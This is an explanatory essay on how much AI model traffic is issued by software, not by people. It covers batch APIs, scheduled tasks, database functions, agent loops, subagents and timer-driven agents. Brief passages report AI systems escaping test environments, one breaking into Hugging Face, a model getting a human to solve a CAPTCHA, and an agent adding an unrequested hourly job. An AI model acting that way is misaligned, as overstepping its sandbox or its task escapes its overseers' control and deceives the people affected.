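# AI requests issued by software: how much traffic has no person behind each call

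## What it means to say that a human initiates every call

An AI model such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a program that runs on a company's servers and responds to text with text. A *call*, or request, is one message to such a model and its one response. People send calls when they type into a chat window, but programs can send them too. For example, a shop's software may send each new customer review to a model overnight and save the answers, with nobody at a keyboard. People often bring up the idea that a human initiates every call when arguing over whether AI systems are tools under human control. The idea can mean at least three things, some easier to defend than others.

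### What a call consists of

Models read and write text in *tokens*, each roughly three quarters of an English word, so a 600-word email is about 800 tokens. Providers usually charge by the token for calls from programs. Each call contains everything the model has to work with: the instructions, any documents, and the earlier turns of the conversation, which the software sends again each time. When the response is complete, the model stops computing until another call arrives.

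A program sends calls to a model through an *API* (application programming interface) rather than a chat window. To use it, a programmer opens an account with the provider and gets an *API key*, a long string of characters that works much like a password. Each call includes the key, which the provider uses to decide whether to answer and which account to bill, but the provider can't tell from the key whether anyone is present. The same key works in a script that sends one call when someone presses a button and in a script that sends ten thousand calls between midnight and 4 a.m.

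Even a chat message reaches the model through software, because the browser or phone app packages the typed words and sends them on. A call's type therefore depends on what triggered it. A *person-issued call* goes out because somebody typed, spoke or clicked at that moment, while a *software-issued call* is one a program sends with no human act at that moment, for example because the clock reached 3 a.m. or a file arrived. Either kind can come through an API or a chat app. A developer who tests a prompt by hand sends person-issued calls through the API, and a chat app may send an extra call of its own to title the conversation.

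### The claim and what hangs on it

To say that a human initiates every call is to claim that AI systems act only when a person asks. This assumes that a model does nothing between calls, which is true of the way providers run them, and that a person is behind each call. If both are true, the claim is reassuring about control, because people can stop the system by not asking.

A model that waits for input will respond to whatever sends it, whether a person or a timer. The first premise, that models wait for input, therefore does not imply the second, that a person sends it. Writers on AI often conflate the two, mostly because they were arguing about whether advanced AI will have goals of its own.

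### Tools and agents

The modern argument goes back to Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), the published record of a phone call and emails between Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern traces the idea of "tool AI" to this exchange. They were discussing the Singularity Institute, a group that warned of powerful AI systems pursuing goals harmful to people. Karnofsky proposed a system that would work like Google Maps. "You tell it your goal," he wrote, and it gives you instructions for reaching that goal; if you dislike them, you change the constraints and it tries again.

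He also sketched the design in a few lines of code. The program turns the user's input into a scoring rule. It predicts the outcome of every possible action from a fixed body of data, scores each outcome, and reports the best action to the user. This comes close to the claim that a human initiates every call, because a person's input starts the program, but the person gives that input only once. The loop runs the prediction function again for each action, so if that function were a model behind an API, one question could set off thousands of calls that nobody typed.

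Tallinn wrote that someone could also replace the human user by connecting a trivial "master" program to the system, which would query it repeatedly and act on the answers. His example was a program that keeps asking which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Asked whether such a loop would be easy to add, Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely." Tallinn also expected rival groups to cut the time their systems spent waiting for the next human interaction. Karnofsky agreed that this pressure would exist but thought it not very relevant, because his concern was a greedy or malicious user.

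Karnofsky's better-known statement came a year later, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), which defined tools and agents by their instructions. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a data set. A tool then summarises the calculation for a user to consider, while an agent executes the action. This definition of "agent" is broader than the current product sense, a model that uses tools in a loop, with each result leading to a further call. He argued that most software calculates an action separately from executing it, so programmers can usually choose the tool version.

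That definition doesn't specify who starts the calculation. A program that works out the best delivery routes every ten minutes and shows them on a wall screen is a tool by Karnofsky's test, even though no one asks it for them. He also allowed a tool to collect data through a fixed set of safe actions, giving Google's API as an example, and allowed developers to skip particular steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable. In his proposal, the human safeguard comes after the tool gives its answer and before anyone acts on it. A commenter in the thread *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* pointed out that agents in Karnofsky's sense were already common, such as scripts that check on servers and send mail under certain conditions, or the robot that cleaned the commenter's living room.

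In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offered a fuller picture of powerful AI without a self-willed machine at its centre. He described advanced AI as a large collection of services, each of which performs a bounded task. His model case is translation, in which the service takes in text, returns text and is then finished. People are the source of demand, and the collection includes the service of developing new services "in response to human demand."

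Humans initiate AI services in the sense that they determine which services exist, but they may not initiate each request. Drexler defines services as "tasks performed to serve a client" and adds that in software engineering the client and the server may both be computational processes. He counts "a host of services buried within other services" among the AI services already in wide use. On his account, the planning and perception software in a self-driving car serves the car's other components, so the client is a program when one component queries another.

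### Recent statements

In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and crypto, argued on X that fears of runaway AI had proved wrong. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, quoted his statement on human oversight that "Models need context, they must be heavily prompted, the output must be verified." Sacks wrote that people must also repeat this process "to achieve meaningful business value." The longer extract in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) shows that he was describing a division of labour in which models are "still at zero" at setting their own objectives. His statement on oversight therefore describes what it takes to get useful work out of a model. It would not be refuted by a firm whose programs prompted models around the clock with nobody checking the results, though Sacks would expect that firm to get little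 for its money.

Drexler (2025) is more exact in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, where he writes that current systems show "responsive agency", meaning that they apply intelligence to tasks "when prompted or given a role." Including "or given a role" makes this much weaker than the claim that a human initiates every call. A model with the standing role of sorting a mailbox acts on each new email, whether or not the person who assigned the role is present. Drexler also describes systems made up of dozens of models "instantiated on demand," and he doesn't say that the demand must come from a person.

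Stronger wording appeared in the summer of 2026. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, wrote in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, that there was no reason to expect even a superintelligent AI to do anything "other than sit there waiting for some input from us." The philosopher Boudry quoted that line with approval in *What Does AI Want?* and went further, writing that these systems will "just sit there impassively until the end of time" unless you ask them something.

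In context, Boudry and Kaplan were both arguing about goals, although Boudry's sentence, taken literally, is the strongest form of the claim that a human initiates every call. Kaplan argued that computers have no intentions "independent of what they are instructed to do." His example was an OpenAI system that got out of its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thought this supported him, because the system then finished its assigned task and reported the results. By his own account, however, one assignment led to a long run of steps that no person requested individually. One of Boudry's readers cited the same incident against him, writing that the system had moved its operations across public services over a weekend "without any human intervention."

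Chai and Railton (2026) make a more guarded version of the point about goals in *Agency in Humans and AI*. They write that, for now, the humans who operate AI systems mostly specify the goals, such as a passenger's destination or an engineer's coding task, and the system works out the sub-goals and plans. Yet one of their simplest examples of an agent is a robot vacuum cleaner that sets off periodically to check the dust and turns itself on or off accordingly. A human can therefore set a system's goal without starting each run, as the owner does by buying the vacuum to keep the floor clean.

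Opponents of the tool view also tend to argue about goals and means. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book about AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that language models are "already taking initiative." They cite an OpenAI model, o1, that broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and another that found a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA for it. In both cases, the model chose means that people did not expect. These examples count against the idea that a tool stays within its instructions, but they don't establish who or what issued the calls.

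### Three readings

Initiating a call is separate from reading its output. A person can type a question and never read the answer, or read the answer to a call that a program sent overnight. Only initiation affects whether people could stop a system by not sending it requests.

The *strict reading* of the claim is that a person issues each call. The *session reading* is that each call serves a request a person made in the same session. The *setup reading* requires only that a person set up the process that issues the call.

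A hypothetical day at a small online shop shows how the three differ. The owner types a question about sales tax into a chat window, which takes one call. She then tells a coding agent to repair the checkout page and waits while it reads files, tries a fix and runs tests. This takes 40 calls, and only the first follows directly from her typing. Overnight, a script she wrote last year sends the day's 200 reviews to a model for sorting. An hourly job, which the coding agent added during an earlier repair, also sends the error log to a model, making 24 calls a day. She did not ask for this job and does not know it exists.

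| Source of the calls | Calls | Pass strict | Pass session | Pass setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed question | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Checkout repair | 40 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Overnight review sorting | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Hourly log check | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 265 | 2 | 41 | 241 |

The typed question counts as human-initiated under every reading. The agent's later calls don't count under the strict reading, but they do under the session reading, because she asked for the repair and is waiting for it. The review sorting doesn't count under the session reading, since she made no request that night, but it does under the setup reading, since she wrote the script and set the timer. The log check doesn't count even under the setup reading, unless it is enough that she set up the agent that set up the check. That depends on how many steps may lie between a person's decision and the process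 that issues the call, and none of the authors above proposes a limit.

A human initiates under 1 percent, 15 percent, or 91 percent of the shop's calls, depending on the definition, and each count is correct. The session definition also needs a rule for when a session ends. If an agent works all weekend on an instruction from Friday afternoon, its work belongs to the same session only if sessions can last that long.

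The quoted statements fit these readings fairly well. Boudry's sentence, as worded, requires the strict or the session reading, because a script that runs while nobody is asking anything would contradict it. Kaplan's use of the Hugging Face break-in requires at least the session reading, with a session defined broadly. Drexler's "given a role" requires only the setup reading. The readings also differ in what happens when the person goes silent. If the shop owner stops typing, the chat calls stop at once and the agent's calls stop when the repair is done, but the review script runs again the next night.

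## Batch jobs, scheduled pipelines and data labeling

The online shop's review script is both a *batch job* and a *pipeline*. It is a batch job because it submits the day's 200 reviews together and collects the answers later. A pipeline is a fixed sequence of processing steps that runs on a schedule or when some event occurs, and a timer starts this one every night. Either can exist without the other. An analyst may submit a one-off batch by hand, and a nightly program may send its calls one at a time and wait for each answer.

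### How a batch job runs

The sequence in OpenAI's *Batch API*, a guide for programmers, is typical:

1. A program writes a text file with one request on each line. Each request contains its full instructions and an ID that the customer chooses, such as a ticket number.
2. The program uploads the file and tells OpenAI to create a batch from it.
3. OpenAI's software checks the file, queues the requests and tries to run them all within 24 hours.
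4. A program on the customer's side checks the batch's status from time to time until it reads "completed".
5. That program downloads the results and uses the IDs to match answers to requests, because the answers can come back in a different order. Failed requests go into a separate error file.

No part of a batch job requires a person, though a person could do most steps by hand. The sample code in Anthropic's *Batch processing* checks the job's status every 60 seconds. Google's *Batch API* also supports webhooks, which are messages that Google's servers send to the customer's server when a job finishes, so the next step can start automatically.

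When a person submits a batch by hand, the provider's queue still determines when each call reaches the model. If an analyst uploads a file of 50,000 requests at 5 p.m. and goes home, most of the calls may run while she is asleep. These calls are software-issued even though a person submitted the file.

Google sells batch processing through both the Gemini API and Google Cloud. Google Cloud's *Batch inference with Gemini* lists different terms from the Gemini API's. All four services below charge half the normal price for batch processing.

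| Service | Largest batch | Time window | Cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50,000 requests or 200 MB | 24 hours; returns whatever finished in time | Takes up to 10 minutes, while requests in progress finish |
| Anthropic | 100,000 requests or 256 MB | 24 hours; most batches finish within one | May not take effect at once; no charge for requests that never ran |
| Google (Gemini API) | 2 GB file | Target of 24 hours; expires after 48 with no results | Stops new requests from running |
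| Google Cloud | 200,000 requests; 1 GB file | Up to 72 hours in the queue, then 24 hours to run | Customer receives and pays for completed work only |

Customers with more requests than this can submit up to 2,000 new batches an hour to OpenAI. At 50,000 requests each, that would be 100 million requests an hour, but a separate limit on queued tokens would probably keep most customers well below that.

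A batch can also produce calls that nobody intended. If a customer's program sends Google the same job twice, perhaps because it lost its connection and tried again, Google creates two jobs and runs every request twice. Anthropic warns that batches can slightly exceed the spending limit a customer has set, because so many requests run at once.

### Interactive and batch requests

Engineers who run models also divide requests into interactive and batch, but for a different purpose. *Shift Parallelism* (Hidayetoglu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes both kinds in production at Snowflake, a cloud database company. Interactive requests arrive one or a few at a time from senders who notice every delay, while batch requests arrive by the thousand or the million from senders who care only about when the whole job is done.

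Interactive and batch work call for different arrangements of processors, because the arrangement that returns a single answer fastest is not the one that processes the most text per second. A system that switches between arrangements as traffic changes responded up to 1.51 times faster on interactive work and handled 50 percent more text on batch work than a standard arrangement tuned for speed. Requests that can wait let an operator use its machines fully, which probably explains the half-price discount. Google Cloud, for example, holds batch jobs in a queue when other customers have filled its capacity.

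Whether a request counts as interactive depends on how long the sender can wait, not on whether the sender is a person. Hidayetoglu and colleagues class agents as interactive, along with chatbots, even though a person issues few of an agent's calls. A fraud check that runs whenever somebody pays by card would also be interactive, although the shopper never asked a model for anything. Treating a provider's "interactive" share as the share of calls issued by people therefore overestimates the latter.

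### Timers and events

The simplest way to start a program without a person is a timer. Many servers have a scheduler called cron, which runs a command at times set by a short expression. For example, "0 9 * * 1-5" means 9:00 every weekday. An event trigger starts a program when something happens in another system, such as an email arriving or a programmer proposing a code change.

Scheduled and event-triggered requests used to require some programming, but consumer assistants now let users set them up in a chat window. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a user can write "Let me know when my package is delivered," and ChatGPT will set up an hourly check of the user's Gmail. Free users can have three active tasks, each running at most once a day. Pro subscribers can have 15, each running up to once an hour, for a maximum of 360 runs a day. New Gmail or Slack messages and activity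 on the code-hosting site GitHub can also trigger tasks. Event-triggered tasks can run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day for each user, and a run may take more than one call.

A monitoring task makes calls whether or not it finds anything. OpenAI tells users that a completed task can count against their plan's allowance even when it posts no update, because the model still did the processing. Someone who gets one update a month from an hourly task may be responsible for about 720 runs.

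Google offers scheduled tasks in Gemini Spark, an assistant for subscribers that runs on Google's servers and keeps working when the user's phone or computer is off. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* describes tasks that start at set times, when a matching email arrives, or when there is news on a chosen topic, such as a new food pop-up in the user's city. A user can have up to 50 active schedules and 15 tasks running at once.

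OpenAI recommends running a task once in an ordinary chat, refining the result, and then telling ChatGPT in the same chat when to run it again. The person reviews the first run and can correct the answer. Later runs apply the same instruction to new emails or calendar entries that the person may not have looked at.

Anthropic makes the same distinction in the rules for Claude Code, its coding agent. Users can save an instruction to run on a timer, on a GitHub event, or when another program sends a message to a dedicated web address. One suggested use is to have a monitoring tool start a run when errors rise, so the agent can investigate the cause and draft a fix. The saved instruction counts as the task's assignment, but it is "not live user input" and can't serve as consent to any action the agent takes during the run. It shows only that an authorised session on the account saved it earlier.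 Anthropic therefore treats the person who wrote it as absent, even though the resulting commits carry that person's GitHub name.

Users don't always write the instructions for their scheduled tasks. OpenAI says that connecting a bank account to ChatGPT may automatically create a weekly task that sends a "Weekly finances update". The user can pause or delete the task. These calls contradict the strict and session readings of the claim that a human initiates every call. They fit the setup reading only if connecting the account counts as setting up the task, or if the person who set it up can be an OpenAI employee who designed the feature.

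### Model functions inside databases

Companies can also call models from within a database, where one line of code can produce a very large number of calls. SQL is the standard language for querying databases, and several vendors have added functions to it that send text to a model. *Cortex AISQL* (2025) describes Snowflake's functions, including ones for filtering rows by a condition written in plain English, sorting them into categories and summarising them. In Google Cloud's *The AI.CLASSIFY function*, a three-line query sorts every product review in a table under one of four headings, such as billing or shipping.

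A person who runs such a query by hand acts once for the whole table. Perhaps more often, the query runs as part of a pipeline. Snowflake's *Smarter AI Queries* (2026) reports that customers run these functions over "hundreds of millions of rows on a daily schedule". Google Cloud's *Generative AI overview* describes a mode, still in preview, that extends its functions to millions or billions of rows.

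The number of model calls can be lower or higher than the number of rows. The database may discard most rows with a simple test, such as a date range, before any text reaches a model. But a function that matches two tables by meaning may have to compare pairs of rows, and two tables of 1,000 rows each have a million possible pairs.

Snowflake's *Optimizing Query Execution in Cortex AISQL* describes a query that asks for a summary of research papers from 2010 to 2015 whose abstracts and images both concern the energy efficiency of databases. A model has to label each abstract and each image as relevant or not. Before running a query, a database plans the order of operations. The first plan ran one of these labeling steps before matching papers with their images, which led to more than 110,000 model calls. A plan that took the cost of model calls into account needed only 330. The analyst's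 query was the same, so the planning software determined whether one human request led to hundreds of calls or more than a hundred thousand.

### Labeling data with a model

That query is a small example of data labeling, which means attaching a category, score or yes-or-no answer to each item in a collection. Firms traditionally paid people to do this. When a model does it, someone first writes instructions with a definition of each label and rules for doubtful items. A program then sends a separate call for each item, containing the instructions and the item.

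The output needs a fixed format because another program will read it. Google lets customers specify the fields of every answer, so a labeling job might allow only a category from a list and an urgency from 1 to 5. This prevents answers like "probably billing, but it could be shipping", but it also forces the model to pick a category when none fits, unless the list includes one for "unclear".

A company may use the labels directly, for example to send a complaint to the right department. It may also use them to filter documents, keeping only those that a model has marked as well written. Labels can also train a second model. A large model might label 100,000 examples so that the company can train a small, cheap one to label the rest.

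Google Cloud lists data annotation among the main uses of its batch service, and OpenAI lists classifying large datasets as a typical job. Google's *Batch Mode in the Gemini API* reports that one customer, Reforged Labs, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to analyse and label large numbers of video ads every month.

People usually check a sample of the labels. Suppose a reviewer reads 200 random items and disagrees with the model's label on 12. The estimated error rate is 6 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 10 percent. The sample is also nearly useless for rare categories. If one item in 200 is a report of fraud, the reviewer will see about one, which is too few to estimate how many the model misses. A better check draws a separate sample from each category, plus some items that the model marked "unclear".

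### A worked example: 20,000 support tickets a night

A company that receives 20,000 support tickets a day might have a model sort them overnight. Snowflake describes a pipeline of this kind, in which software first transcribes any phone calls so every ticket reaches the model as text.

With one ticket per call, the company makes 20,000 × 365 = 7.3 million calls a year. If the instructions take 400 tokens, an average ticket 200 and the answer 20, each night uses 12 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens, or 4.38 billion and 146 million a year.

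OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in its GPT-6 family. At those rates, the input costs $438 a year and the output $73, for a total of $511, or about $256 with the batch discount. Anthropic charges the same rates for Claude Haiku 5.5, its model for high-volume tasks like this one. The file for one night would be about 60 MB, so it would fit into a single batch at either company.

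Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different results:

| Version | Calls per year | Cost, immediate | Cost, batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, one ticket per call | 7.3 million | $511 | $256 |
| The same, with 200 tokens of reasoning before each answer | 7.3 million | $1,241 | $621 |
| The same as the first, with 20 tickets per call | 365,000 | $234 | $117 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one ticket per call | 7.3 million | $51,100 | $25,550 |

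The second row matters because many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for it as output. Cost estimates based on the length of the answers can miss this. In the third row, the program puts 20 tickets into each call, so it sends the instructions once for every 20 tickets. This cuts the number of calls by 95 percent and gives the company the same labels, at some risk that the model confuses one ticket with another. A count of calls is therefore a poor measure of how much work software has handed to a model, and tokens are worth counting too.

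Much automated work may never go through a batch service because the discount can be too small to justify the setup. With the cheap model, it saves $255 a year, which is less than a day of a programmer's time costs. With GPT-6 Astra, it saves $25,550. A firm that uses a small model may well send its nightly calls through the ordinary API, where they are harder to recognize as batch jobs.

Someone writes the instructions for the nightly run, tests them on a few dozen tickets, and sets the timer. If a reviewer then checks 200 labels every week and someone revises the categories every quarter, people work on the run 57 times in the first year, including the setup, or once for every 128,000 calls. They send calls themselves only during the initial tests. Like the shop's review script, the nightly run has a person behind its calls only under the setup reading.

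The weekly check covers 10,400 labels a year, about one in 700. The reviewer spends 15 seconds on each, or 43 hours a year, which costs $1,300 at $30 an hour. That is more than twice the cost of all the calls at full price, so the company could save more by reducing review time than by reducing the cost of the calls. Checking every ticket would take about 30,000 hours a year, or roughly 15 full-time staff, and would leave the company little reason to use a model.

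### Moving a person nearer to the call

The company could get the same labels in several ways, and they place people at different distances from each call.

| Design | Last human act before the call | Typical delay | If all staff stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A support worker clicks "classify" | The click | Seconds | Calls stop |
| Each new ticket triggers an immediate call | A customer sends the ticket | Seconds | Calls continue |
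| A nightly timer sends immediate calls | A customer sends the ticket | Up to a day | Calls continue |
| A nightly timer submits a batch | A customer sends the ticket | Up to two days | Calls continue |

When an event trigger replaces the timer, every call follows within seconds of a customer pressing "send", and the traffic rises and falls with the customers' day. But the customer was writing to the company and may not know that a model is involved. She can't change the instructions or stop the system, and she can prevent a call only by not sending her complaint. The staff who could stop the system are no more involved in each call than they were with the timer. A human act just before a call is therefore weak evidence of human control, at least when the person who acts isn't the person in charge.

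Batch and immediate processing differ mainly in what happens after submission. With immediate calls, an engineer who notices a mistake in the instructions can stop the program, and at most a few more calls will go out. With a batch, the program has already submitted the whole night's calls, so the engineer has to find the batch and ask the provider to cancel it, and by then the calls may have finished. But a batch may wait in a queue before it starts, and until then a person can still cancel all of it.

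Some scheduled jobs involve a person only after the model has run, when its output needs approval. ChatGPT's scheduled tasks, for example, may pause for the user's review before they send a message or change data in a connected app. If the task is to answer an email, the model has already read it and drafted a reply by then, so the user decides whether to send the reply but had no part in starting the call. A job that sorts support tickets may not need approval at all, because its output is only a label in a database.

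## Calls triggered by another model's output

A *model-to-model call* is one whose content or timing depended on a model's output, either from a different model or from an earlier call to the same one. Many calls go out only because of such output, whereas in a batch job a program sets the list of calls before the first one runs. Agents are the most familiar source of model-to-model calls.

### The agent loop

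A model can only write text. In an agent, a surrounding program, which engineers call the *harness*, gives the model a list of tools, reads its output and runs whatever tool the output names. A short version of the shop's checkout repair might take five calls:

| Call | New material in the call | Model's output | Issued by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The owner's instruction | Tool call: open the checkout code | Person |
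| 2 | The code | Tool call: run the tests | Software |
| 3 | Two failed tests | Tool call: change one line | Software |
| 4 | Confirmation of the change | Tool call: run the tests again | Software |
| 5 | Passing tests | A written summary, with no tool call | Software |

Each call also repeats the material from the earlier ones. The fifth output names no tool, so the harness shows it to the owner and waits for her. She issued only the first call. The harness sent the other four, but the model's output triggered them and determined much of their content.

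People can also take part in the middle of a loop. Some harnesses prompt the user to approve a command before running it, and some give the model a tool for asking the user a question, with the answer returned as the tool's result. The owner may have clicked "allow" just before call 4, but a count based on the call's contents would still attribute that call to the tool.

### How many calls follow one typed task

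For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs of their own daily work with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The logs cover 43 developers and 4,265 sessions between September 2025 and June 2026. A *session* is a continuing conversation with the agent, a *request* is one task the user types, and a *step* is one model call and any tool calls it produces. The first step of each request is user-initiated, and the rest are tool-initiated.

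The average session had 8.9 user-initiated steps and 73.6 tool-initiated ones, so software issued 89 percent of the calls. A typed task took 8.8 model calls on average, but the median was two. About one task in ten took 21 calls or more, and one in a hundred took at least 87.

These figures slightly understate how often people were involved. If a user typed a message while the agent was working, the harness delivered it with the next tool result, and Zhu and colleagues counted that step as tool-initiated. The figures also leave out users' approvals of tool calls. In the Codex logs, however, nine out of ten timed tool calls had a delay of less than a quarter of a second beyond the tool's own running time, which is too short for anyone to read a command and click. Even if a person had approved every tenth tool call, and each approval counted as issuing the next model call, software would still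 have issued about 80 percent of the total.

Forty-three developers in one research circle are a narrow sample, but much larger datasets give similar results. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covers a week of sampled US traffic from GitHub Copilot's coding agent, with 3.2 million users. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) covers several Microsoft 365 products, including a research agent and an ordinary workplace chat assistant.

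| Application | Study | Calls in the data | Calls per typed message | Share issued by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and Codex | Zhu and colleagues | 357,161 | 8.8 | 89% |
| GitHub Copilot agent | Liu and colleagues | 760.5 million | 8.0 | 87% |
| Microsoft 365 Deep Research | Arya and colleagues | 17.0 million | 9.4 | 89% |
| Microsoft 365 Enterprise Chat | Arya and colleagues | 104.0 million | 2.5 | 60% |

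The chat figure may matter most for estimating all traffic, because chat produced about 50 times as many calls a day as Deep Research. The Enterprise Chat data cover one day and the Deep Research data cover eight. Counting only one call per typed message in a chat product would miss three calls out of five.

The Copilot figure depends on the averaging method. Liu and colleagues report a mean of 6.6 calls per typed message, but their totals, 760.5 million calls and 95.1 million messages, give 8.0. The lower figure probably comes from calculating the ratio for each session and then averaging across sessions, which gives a two-minute session as much weight as a three-hour one. Dividing the totals is better for estimating a share of traffic.

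People issue few of the calls, but waiting for their messages takes up most of the session time. In the *TraceLab* logs, these waits made up 92 percent of total session time, partly because some users left sessions open for days. When Zhu and colleagues capped each wait at an hour, the share fell to 64 percent. The median wait for a user's next message was 1.4 minutes, and one wait in ten lasted longer than 20.6 minutes. The median tool finished in 0.3 seconds.

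*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports similar pauses in a day of production traffic. The traffic came from a coding agent (35,037 sessions), a search agent that answers questions (141,376 sessions) and an office assistant (2,386 sessions) similar to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. In the median coding session, models and tools were active for only 20 percent of the time, and most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes. But an agent may also pause while it waits for another agent to finish, so a long gap doesn't prove that a person issued the next call.

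### Subagents

Some tool calls start another agent. A coding agent with a large task may write instructions such as "find every place where the code calculates sales tax" and hand them to a *subagent*, which runs its own loop and returns a report. No person issues any of the subagent's calls, including the first, because the main agent writes the subagent's prompt. The user can usually see that a subagent is running but may never read its instructions.

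Model calls made by subagents are easy to miscount. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) treats a subagent's whole run as part of the main agent's tool call. This makes sense for measuring delays, but anyone counting only the main loop's model calls would miss the subagent's.

In *SMetric*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied two large processor clusters that serve a commercial coding agent on Alibaba's platform. Their records label each call as triggered by a user, by the agent or by the need to summarise a long conversation, and agent-triggered calls dominate. Subagents have their own sessions, which start with context copied from the main agent's session. An analyst who assumed that a person opens every session would therefore attribute agent-started calls to people.

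### Graders

A *grader* is a model that judges another model's output. The harness sends the grader that output and a list of criteria, and the grader returns a score or verdict. A company might use a grader to check whether a drafted reply to a customer follows the refund policy. If the grader rejects the draft, the harness can send it back to the first model with the objections, so one typed question may lead to a draft, a rejection, a second draft and an approval. The customer sees only the second draft, perhaps after a longer wait.

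Developers also use graders when no user is present. To compare two versions of a prompt, a team might run each on 1,000 stored questions and have a model grade all 2,000 answers. One command would then trigger 4,000 calls, half of them to the grader.

### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier screens text for signs of misuse, such as a request for help with a weapon. The provider or the company running the application can screen the user's message, the model's answer, or both. The check runs when text arrives, and users normally notice it only when it blocks something.

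Whether these checks belong in a count of calls depends on what counts as a model. Some classifiers are language models that take a policy as input and generate a verdict, so running one fits the definition of a call. Others are much smaller programs that return only a probability. A company that uses a language model to screen both the input and the output of every call triples its number of calls, although the checks may use few tokens.

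### Routers

A router chooses which model should handle a message, for instance by sending simple questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. It adds a call only if it is itself a model rather than a fixed rule, such as one based on message length. Users may see the name of the chosen model, but often see only the answer.

In Microsoft's Enterprise Chat, 64 percent of calls went to a different model from the previous call, according to Arya and colleagues. Several models therefore often work on one conversation, but the figure doesn't show how the software chose them. Chang and colleagues tested a system that made an extra model call before answering each question, to decide whether to search a collection of documents. It skipped the search for 90 percent of the test questions.

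### Summarising calls

An agent's context grows with every tool result and eventually approaches the limit of what the model can read. The harness then calls a model to summarise the conversation so far and continues from the summary. Engineers call this *compaction*. The length of the context usually triggers it, but users can also request it, and the summarising call then counts as person-issued. Coding agents often display a notice when compaction happens.

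Compaction is uncommon but involves a lot of text. Liu and colleagues found it in 7.8 percent of Copilot sessions. Zhu and colleagues inferred it from sudden drops in context length in 9.7 percent of the sessions they studied. Of those drops, 86 percent came mid-loop, with no new message from the user. In the production traffic that Chang and colleagues studied, the average summarising call read 176,000 tokens and wrote 5,000.

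In the sessions studied, the coding agent's harness made 3,170 summarising calls and 2,684 other calls outside the main loop, such as safety checks on proposed actions and checks for agents repeating themselves. Together, these came to about one call for every six sessions. At least 92 percent of sessions had no safety or repetition check of this kind, so the harness can't have sent every action to a separate model for approval.

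Chang and colleagues don't report the total number of model calls, so the exact share of these auxiliary calls is unknown. If the coding agent averaged 40.6 calls per session, as Copilot's did, the day's total would be about 1.4 million, and 0.4 percent of those would be auxiliary calls. With the higher *TraceLab* average, the share would be 0.2 percent. Most software-issued calls in a coding agent therefore come from the ordinary loop. The search agent's records contain 373,678 web searches, which don't count as model calls because they went to a search service.

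### One coding task from prompt to total

Suppose a developer types "The checkout test is failing, please fix it." The main loop takes nine calls, the *TraceLab* average rounded up. One tool call starts a subagent, which for this example also takes nine calls. When the main agent finishes, a grader reads the change and approves it. The company also uses a language model to screen the input and output of each call.

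| Source of calls | Basis | Calls | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed prompt | The developer's message | 1 | 1 |
| Rest of the main loop | Measured average | 8 | 9 |
| Subagent | Assumed average loop | 9 | 18 |
| Grader | Assumed single check | 1 | 19 |
| Safety classifiers | Assumed two checks per call | 38 | 57 |

The table leaves out compaction because a task of this size would probably finish without it. The *TraceLab* logs contain only one compaction for every 235 calls.

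The developer issued one call out of 57, or just under 2 percent. If only the main loop were counted, the share would be 11 percent. For a median task with no extras, it would be 50 percent, since the agent would make only two calls. The share depends as much on the company's design as on the difficulty of the task. Two-thirds of the calls come from classifiers that the developer probably doesn't know about, so an estimate should state whether it includes classifier calls. Under the session reading, the claim that a human initiates every call still holds for all 57.

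### Agents that wake on a timer

Some agents run their loop on a schedule. OpenClaw's *heartbeat* feature wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default, according to *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026). The timer works like those in scheduled pipelines, but it starts an agent rather than a fixed sequence of steps, so the number of calls depends on what the agent finds.

*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) describes how the software then sends the model a standard prompt and a short file of things to check, such as pending tasks. The model can respond with tool calls, and the loop continues until the model has nothing more to do. By default, the user sees nothing in the chat window unless the agent has something to report.

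At the default setting, an agent wakes 48 times a day and makes at least 48 calls. If its owner also types two tasks a day, they add about 18 calls at the *TraceLab* average of 8.8 per task. Even if the agent never found anything to do, the owner would have issued only two of the 66 calls, or 3 percent. If she typed no tasks for a week, the agent would still make at least 336 calls.

Heartbeat checks run in the same session as the owner's conversation. Sorting calls by session alone would therefore wrongly count a 4 a.m. check as part of her last conversation, even though it doesn't serve any request she made that night.

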